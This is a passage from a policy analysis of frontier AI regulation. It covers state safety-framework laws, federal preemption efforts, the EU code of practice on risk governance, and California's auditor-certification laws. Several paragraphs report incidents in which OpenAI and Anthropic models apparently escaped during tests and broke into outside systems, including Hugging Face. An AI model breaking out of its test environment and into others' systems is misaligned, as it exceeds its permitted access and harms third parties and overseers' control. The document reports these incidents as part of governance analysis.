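One plausible explanation is that planning makes managers notice cheap improvements they had overlooked, and that once they have made these, the yearly plan becomes a formality. Frontier AI might not run out of improvements so soon, because each new model brings new dangers to study. In other ways, the AI laws are less likely to work than the planning laws were. A plant that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, while a developer that delays a model loses sales. Pollution is also easier to measure, since a plant can count it in pounds and neighbours can look up the figures. However,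 the plants reported their own figures, so some of the improvement may not have been real, and states that chose to pass planning laws may have differed from other states in ways the study did not capture.

### Weak plans

A company can satisfy a management-based law by writing an undemanding plan and following it. Suppose Developer A promises 20 safety tests before each release and runs 18, while Developer B promises five and runs all five. Only A has broken the law, although it tested its model far more thoroughly, and its lawyers will probably advise it to promise fewer tests in future.

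A company can also weaken its published plan without anyone's permission, as long as it posts the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws would allow a change like the one Anthropic made to its promise to pause.

Requiring developers to cover certain topics is only a partial remedy. They must address internal governance and the theft of their models, because both are among the ten listed topics. But the lists do not set standards for how to handle each topic, so a few vague sentences on each might be enough. New York is somewhat stricter than Illinois, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of their approach. New York's new office can also add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is much more specific about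 who must be responsible for what.

Audits check whether a company does what it has promised. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier draft of the bill required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois became the first state to require them. The auditor must see unredacted documents, explain any important departure from the law's requirements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. An auditor could therefore report that a company's head of safety has no power to delay a release.

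The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan is ambitious enough, and the developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so it is unclear how strict the auditor will be.

Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare companies. If four developers promise to test for a danger and the fifth does not, journalists, customers and legislators can ask the fifth why. The frameworks must also describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so other companies may have to address a good practice that one company adopts. But the consensus can also lower standards, because the industry forms it. If every developer reserves the right to release whatever a competitor has released, outsiders comparing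 the frameworks will find no difference to question.

A weak plan does not fully protect a developer from liability, because the New York and Illinois laws leave its duties under other laws intact. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and might use a competitor's stronger plan as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

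Coverage under all three laws depends partly on how much computing power went into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it should depend on the company instead. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They point out that the computing power used to train a model no longer predicts well what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly by reasoning for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training had probably used far less than 10²⁶ operations. A group of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was below the threshold. The computing power used in training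 is also hard to count. A legislature has to decide whether to include what a developer uses to generate training data or spends on a run that fails, and developers can exploit these counting rules to stay just below the threshold. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

Their other main argument is that many dangers aren't specific to any one model. A spy could steal a research secret, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a company could quietly abolish one of its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an AI service is more like a bank than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep watching for them. A drug normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators approve each drug separately. A bank's products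 can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

The argument is particularly strong for corporate governance. A rule that covered only the properties of models would not affect a decision by Anthropic to abolish its Trust or by OpenAI to dissolve its safety committee. Under company-wide rules, a regulator could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention but do not endorse. Such rules would also have developers report new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

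The state laws cover a developer because of its model, but many of the duties they impose concern the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a sensible intermediate step. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research before selling anything would not need a framework, because the states' test is based on revenue. A test based on spending would close this gap.

One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that only a few companies could try it. The states have addressed this by counting affiliates' revenue.

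Dangerous capabilities may also spread to cheaper models from smaller companies, and this objection is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, and argue only that the largest developers will still need rules of their own. The California Legislature made a similar admission in *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A spending threshold could even miss a frontier developer that found a much cheaper way to train its models.

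### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of these laws, despite several attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the California and New York laws as possible prime targets.

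An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure has affected state AI legislation even without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, which then died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

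These three laws overlap enough that the technology industry's main complaint, that companies face different rules in each state, is a weak objection to them. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, protects its safety staff and pays for a yearly audit will meet most of the requirements of all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they are a national standard in practice. At a December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, drew his examples of conflicting state rules from laws on children's online safety. His worry that future laws will define AI products differently is more relevant. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill and opposes a broad federal override of state laws, would leave catastrophic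 risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

The leading proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, although the bill does not list whistleblower protection.

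In November Trahan proposed turning this override into a floor, so that any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. For instance, if Congress required incident reports within 15 days but not audits, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline and its audits. She has not released the full text, and somebody would have to decide whether a state law with faster reporting but weaker audits is more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party will control both houses from January 2027. That makes a floor more likely than a general override, though Trump could veto either.

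Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer may instead follow any federal rule that the state finds at least as strict on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates the Illinois law, so the state's attorney general can act even if federal officials do not.

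## The European Union's code of practice: assigned responsibility and risk culture

The European Union's AI Act sets a safety duty for developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code describes how a company can organise itself to meet that duty. The code covers internal governance in far more detail than the laws of California, New York and Illinois. By signing it, a developer promises to assign responsibility for risk to named roles at every level of the company, give the people in those roles enough money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

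### A binding duty and a voluntary code

The Act places its heaviest duties on companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

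Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission can still find that a company that signs the code has broken the Act, because signing does not create a safe harbour (a legal shield for companies that meet stated conditions). But two law firms explain that the Commission treats signatories differently. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how it complies by other means, and may receive more requests for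 information, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission also considers adherence to the code when it sets a fine, according to Skadden (2025).

### Who must be responsible for what

The code's rules on internal governance are in the chapter's eighth commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must define four responsibilities and allocate them to suit their structure. The right-hand column shows an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient.

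| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with and check this work, including by assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
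| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Under this arrangement, the executive who gains most from a launch is also responsible for its risks, so she cannot leave safety to another department. Because she has a reason to underestimate those risks, a colleague without sales or research targets checks her work. An auditor then tells the board whether those checks are adequate. In a smaller company, one director can take the place of the board committee.

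The company's directors and senior executives must also make sure the people in these roles have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests need the same scarce chips that are used for research and for serving paying customers. The code sets no minimum amounts, but the AI Office can ask a company to justify its choices. For example, if OpenAI, which has signed the code, relies on its Safety and Security Committee for oversight, the AI Office could ask whether the committee has its own staff.

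The code lists examples of how a company might show that it has a healthy risk culture, though a signatory may choose other evidence. In these examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. Anonymous surveys find that employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on the concerns they receive. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities in good faith. This protection from retaliation covers all staff, whereas California and Illinois protect only certain safety employees.

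Another example is giving the people who assess risk enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These incentives could include the safety-linked pay that might have changed OpenAI staff's incentives in 2023, though the code does not mention shares or bonuses.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, a week before a competitor's launch. The developer's safety framework sorts models into tiers by how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model in the third tier needs stronger safeguards, which would take six more weeks to build. Tests put the new model just below that tier.

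The head of product, who is responsible for the risk, wants to release the model, but the chief risk officer objects. The code requires a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and she thinks a proper margin would put the model in the third tier. The dispute between commercial and safety authority is therefore about the size of the margin, which the code requires only to be "appropriate".

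The company has promised not to release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. Unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, this promise has no exception for a competitor's launch. A signatory could try to write such an exception into its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify those criteria in the framework it sends to the AI Office.

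However, the code does not specify who makes the final decision, and it gives the chief risk officer no veto. If the chief executive sides with the head of product, the risk officer can take her objection to the board committee. The head of internal audit can tell the committee if the company departed from its own process. An engineer who ran the tests can use an internal reporting channel or go directly to the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a whistleblower tool. Only the company's own rules can give any of these people the power to stop the release.

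If the company goes ahead, by the release date it must give the AI Office a report that justifies the risk in detail, describes the safety margin and explains how the company reached its decision. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the justification without delay. The AI Office does not have to approve the release, but the chief executive knows that officials will read the justification and can ask for records of key decisions, including the argument with the risk officer. In the two-developer game, this raises *p*, the chance that a regulator detects neglect. The code also makes *s*, the value that the company's governance puts on care, less dependent on one cautious person, because several people have a duty to examine the risk.

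### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It made the same promises about internal governance as the others, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

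Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not on the list of signatories either. The Act's duties still apply to any model with systemic risk that either company offers in the EU.

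### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose it on a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

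The fines are much larger than those in the American state laws. If Anthropic earned about $68 billion in a year, as its third-quarter revenue implied, a 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But 3 percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected to earn more than that by launching early might accept the risk of a fine.

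A company could lose its European sales of the model for as long as a recall lasted. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, publicly raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases" on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would also be politically difficult for the Commission, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

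The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported on them by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent more than 30 companies questions about training data and copyright.

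In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

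On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The companies may rely on the Act's exemptions for research, because the break-ins happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

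The code covers such incidents more clearly than California's SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. Foo (2026), a Reuters reporter, wrote that Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before these became public. This is some evidence that the EU receives early warnings, but the officials did not say whether the companies reported because of the code.

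### Is signing worth it?

A company that refuses to sign the code still has the legal duty and loses only the easier way to prove that it complies, whereas a company that refuses to sign most voluntary pledges takes on no obligation. The Commission can therefore promote detailed governance without forcing every developer to have the same committees. The code also makes a safety framework harder to weaken quietly. A signatory must send the AI Office any new version within five business days, explain what changed and why, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that the American state laws do not set.

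The weakness of this bargain is that it offers "increased trust" to companies that build some of the most dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute therefore thinks others may have to report violations to the Commission. For example, companies that build products on a model can file complaints, and a panel of scientists can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. However, signing the code has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from questions. Developers also cannot know how much following the code would reduce a fine, since no company had paid one by early December 2026.

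The AI Office also needs enough experts to check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups warned that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough experts, the AI Office could confirm that a company had a chief risk officer but could not tell whether she was right about the safety margin.

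### Can anyone inspect a culture?

An inspector can read a whistleblower policy but cannot easily see whether a chief executive welcomes bad news. A company could therefore produce all the evidence the code gives as examples even if its staff had learned not to object.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, raise a similar concern about directors. The Act requires companies to document their decisions, anticipate risks and keep people in charge of AI systems. Although it does not regulate boards directly or give directors new fiduciary duties, Montagnani and Passador argue that these requirements raise expectations of what a careful director will know and do. They fear that directors will respond with what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces judgment. In their view,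 courts should continue to defer to directors only if the directors have actually exercised their own judgment.

Montagnani and Passador write about companies that use AI, for instance in hiring or lending, not developers, but their argument applies at least as well to a developer's board. In the release example, the committee would be performing a ritual if it only checked that the report included a safety margin. To exercise judgment, it would need to ask why the chief risk officer wanted a larger margin and understand the tests well enough to assess the answer.

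One reply to the objection is that a company's culture leaves evidence that inspectors can check. If employees raised 40 concerns in a year and managers acted on none of them, those records would be more informative than a favourable survey. An inspector could also examine whether risk assessors' bonuses depended on launch dates, or compare the company's survey with what whistleblowers reported. Such evidence is better at exposing a bad culture than at proving a good one, because staff who file no complaints may be either content or afraid. The AI Office would therefore do better to investigate specific decisions than to rate a company's culture as a whole.

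### The burden on companies

Kaplan objects that the code demands too much. A signatory's report on a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. The company must usually update the reports on its most capable models every six months if the models have changed. Safety staff who write these reports have less time for testing, and a developer slowed by this work may fall behind competitors that do less of it.

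The code's drafters tried to limit this burden. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to have duties for systemic risk, and these companies can usually afford a few more managers and auditors. The required detail depends on the risk, and smaller companies can write shorter reports. Companies also do not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. The Commission argues that following the code takes less administrative work than proving compliance in another way. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules still cover only the most advanced models.

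Kaplan is right that the code is more specific than the Act, which does not require a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Meta can therefore comply with the Act without having either, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangements control the risks.

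## California's SB 813: private certification in return for legal benefits

In September 2026 California passed SB 813, under which the state will approve private organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. The original bill would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if their models earned a private certificate, but the legislature removed almost all of that protection before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

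### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that governments cannot keep up with AI because public agencies have too little money and too few engineers. It proposes funding better regulation by letting private organisations compete to supply it.

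A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every car company would have to hire one of them, but could choose which and switch. A regulator might search data from the cars for dangerous behaviour, and could fine clients that broke its rules. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would give them a reason to invent cheaper ways of checking. The government would measure the results and could revoke a regulator's licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by lowering safety.

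Private regulation works best when the government can measure its results, as it can by counting car accidents every month. At a frontier AI developer, the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so a private regulator could look successful for years while its clients took large risks.

Competition between private regulators also requires enough clients. Clark and Hadfield warn that if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI, they cannot support several regulators. In one of their more hopeful examples, five countries accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer. Officials sat in on some audits to check the auditors. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers.

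### Ball's exchange

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws on this model but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers every year. To persuade developers to join, Ball proposes a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models.

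Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them, even if they had no contract with that person. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $50 million. The criminal cannot pay, so the hospital sues the chatbot's developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the loss. The hospital might win if it could prove that the developer had ignored warnings that criminals were getting around the chatbot's filters.

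Under Ball's safe harbour, a certified developer would defeat this claim even if the hospital proved ordinary carelessness. The hospital would have to prove reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, which the protection does not cover. The certifier could also withdraw the protection if the developer stopped meeting its standards.

The safe harbour would also not apply if a model escaped during a developer's own tests and harmed outsiders, so it would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the break-in at Hugging Face. It would leave consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. But it could block claims like those that followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting, unless the victims could prove gross negligence.

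Ball would accept weaker versions. A legislature could limit the safe harbour to incidents below a certain size, for example $500 million of property damage. It could also replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

### What California enacted

According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's source was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. The bill's first text, from February 2025, was about how long occupational therapists must keep records. In March, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a version of the exchange of private certification for legal benefits.

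Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show the legal benefit shrinking. In the March 2025 version, certification was an affirmative defence, so the developer in the hospital example could have defeated the claim by producing its certificate. By May the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would have helped the developer much less because a hospital suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. In January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption too. The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6, and nobody in the Senate voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

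Under the enacted law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court may consider the audit and still find the developer negligent, so the law does not provide a safe harbour. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The provision applies whether or not the developer passed, and an audit could also hurt the developer's case. If the auditor had reported the weak filters a year before the attack, the hospital could use the report to argue that the developer knew about them.

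The law and the two proposals behind it compare as follows:

| | Clark and Hadfield | Ball | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the standards? | Government sets the outcomes, private regulators choose the methods | Private bodies | A state agency identifies standards, and private verifiers propose their own methods |
| What does a developer gain? | It meets its legal duty | A safe harbour from tort claims over misuse | A court may consider the audit |
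| What happens to a private body that does its job badly? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection | It can lose its status, with no stated effect on its clients |

SB 813 calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's Government Operations Agency will designate them. Earlier drafts gave this task first to the attorney general and then to a new commission. Under a 2026 draft, the commission would also have written minimum standards and more demanding ones for advanced safety, according to the California State Assembly. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

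An IVO must be able to assess the risks of an AI model or system. Audits under the law examine a company's internal controls and processes, if state law makes them necessary. For example, an IVO could test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, while an auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests promised in its SB 53 safety framework. One organisation may do both. Under an earlier draft, auditors would have decided whether a model itself met minimum safety requirements.

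California therefore certifies the organizations that check developers, so developers themselves have no state certificate to lose. An organization applying for certification must describe its methods and qualifications and show that it manages conflicts of interest. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an organization's certification, taking into account false statements, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, conflicts of interest and failure to follow appropriate standards.

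The law gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria. Nine days after signing it, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline to 1 May 2027.

### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, saying the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". Despite the headline, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Illinois does require large developers to have yearly audits.

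AB 1405 regulates the auditors a company does hire. From January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may conduct the audits of internal controls that the two laws cover. The executive order moved up the deadline for opening the register, but Mondaq gives two dates for the new deadline, 1 May and 1 December 2027. To register, an auditor mainly has to describe its business, qualifications and procedures, so registration is weaker evidence of an auditor's skill than IVO status will be.

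The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, was responsible for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts also banned them from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them accept a job as soon as the audit is over, which gives an auditor who hopes for one a reason to be lenient.

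The auditor's report must describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, how it could correct each fault, and what evidence the auditor could not see. The corrections can involve governance as well as technology. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The client can ignore its recommendations.

The state can investigate complaints and revoke the registration of an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors are not allowed to punish employees who report violations to the authorities.

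### Competing to be lenient

Both California laws let a company choose and pay its own examiner. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but the examiner may still want to be hired again. Suppose an examiner charges a developer $2 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for ten years. If a critical first report makes the developer leave, the examiner keeps that year's fee but loses the $18 million it expected over the next nine years. With so few frontier developers, the examiner would struggle to replace the client.

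Clark and Hadfield's main cautionary example is credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when borrowers began to pay instead. By then, financial regulations had started to depend on the ratings, so a borrower needed a good rating to sell its debt to many banks and pension funds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did not supervise the agencies' work and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies downgraded whole classes of securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield also cite evidence that one agency, S&P, recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

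Ball's remedy is to punish a lenient certifier's clients as well. If one client's model caused great harm because of poor oversight, the government could revoke the certifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

Whether developers chose a strict certifier would depend on how likely they thought revocation was. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delays, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $1 billion. If the developer puts the yearly chance of revocation at 1 percent, its expected loss is $10 million and it chooses the lenient certifier. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 million and it chooses a strict one.

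The chance of revocation may also fall as more developers choose the same certifier. A government might hesitate to remove legal protection from most of the AI industry because of one company's accident. Clark and Hadfield describe this problem with credit ratings. So many financial rules relied on the ratings that regulators could not credibly threaten to remove an agency's approved status. Developers might therefore be safest choosing the lenient certifier that everyone else uses, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

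### The trial in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested another remedy, breaking the financial link between auditors and the companies they audit. Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and its Pollution Control Board could in theory use the reports to punish the factories. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

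*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new system, plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated these auditors' measurements after a random 20 percent of visits. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

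Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported much more accurately and falsely declared fewer plants compliant. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that plants in the new system also emitted lower concentrations of pollution than the others.

The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help by roughly doubling them at some plants, from two to four a year. Officials cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the fall in pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the inspections had little effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

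### What carries over to AI

California's audits have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system, and the trial gives good reason to expect that this conflict will distort reports. As a similar remedy, the state could collect fees from developers and assign auditors itself. A central fund would be easy to run because there are only a few developers. But the researchers changed several things at once, so their result does not show that central payment would work without repeated checks or bonuses.

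Auditors' work can be rechecked only if a second person can measure the same thing. An inspector in Gujarat could take another sample from a chimney and compare it with the auditor's figure and the legal limit. Similarly, a second auditor of an AI developer could count how many of the promised safety tests the company had run, or check whether a warning from staff had reached the board. But two honest experts might disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release, so a regulator could not tell from their disagreement that one of them had been lenient. It also could not easily pay a bonus for accuracy when nobody knew the right answer.

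Random assignment would also be harder because few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A developer may also reasonably object to an auditor who recently examined its main competitor, because the auditor would know both companies' secrets. California could let developers reject an auditor over a specific conflict of interest, as long as they could not keep rejecting auditors until they got a lenient one.

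Finally, an accurate report must have consequences for the company that receives it. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could enforce them, but California has no legal limit on how dangerous a model may be. If an honest auditor found that a developer had broken its published safety framework, the state could seek a penalty under SB 53, but only if it learned of the report. If the developer had followed a weak framework, an honest report would give the state no grounds for that penalty.

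### Is legal protection a fair price?

Ball's main argument for the exchange is that government agencies lack the expertise and speed to regulate frontier AI well. A legislature could order developers to meet a high standard of care, but a weak agency might be unable to write that standard or check whether they met it. If the legal benefits give developers a reason to join, they will pay certifiers and give them the access they need to check safety practices before anyone is hurt.

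He also thinks victims would give up less than it appears, because tort cases are slow, mostly end in dismissal or settlement, and leave victims with only about half of the money awarded, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Juries with no knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards case by case. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are not liable when a customer uses them to commit fraud.

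That comparison also supports the case against Ball, who acknowledges that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. His certified developers, by contrast, would receive their protection under standards that private bodies had yet to write. Strine would instead impose strict liability first and allow a defence only once a company had proved its system safe.

Under this exchange, the hospital also bears a $50 million loss. Ball mentions the American vaccine compensation programme, which pays an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims, but his plan has no similar fund. A legislature could require certified developers to pay into one. This would answer much of the objection about compensation, but it would do little to deter carelessness unless careless developers paid more.

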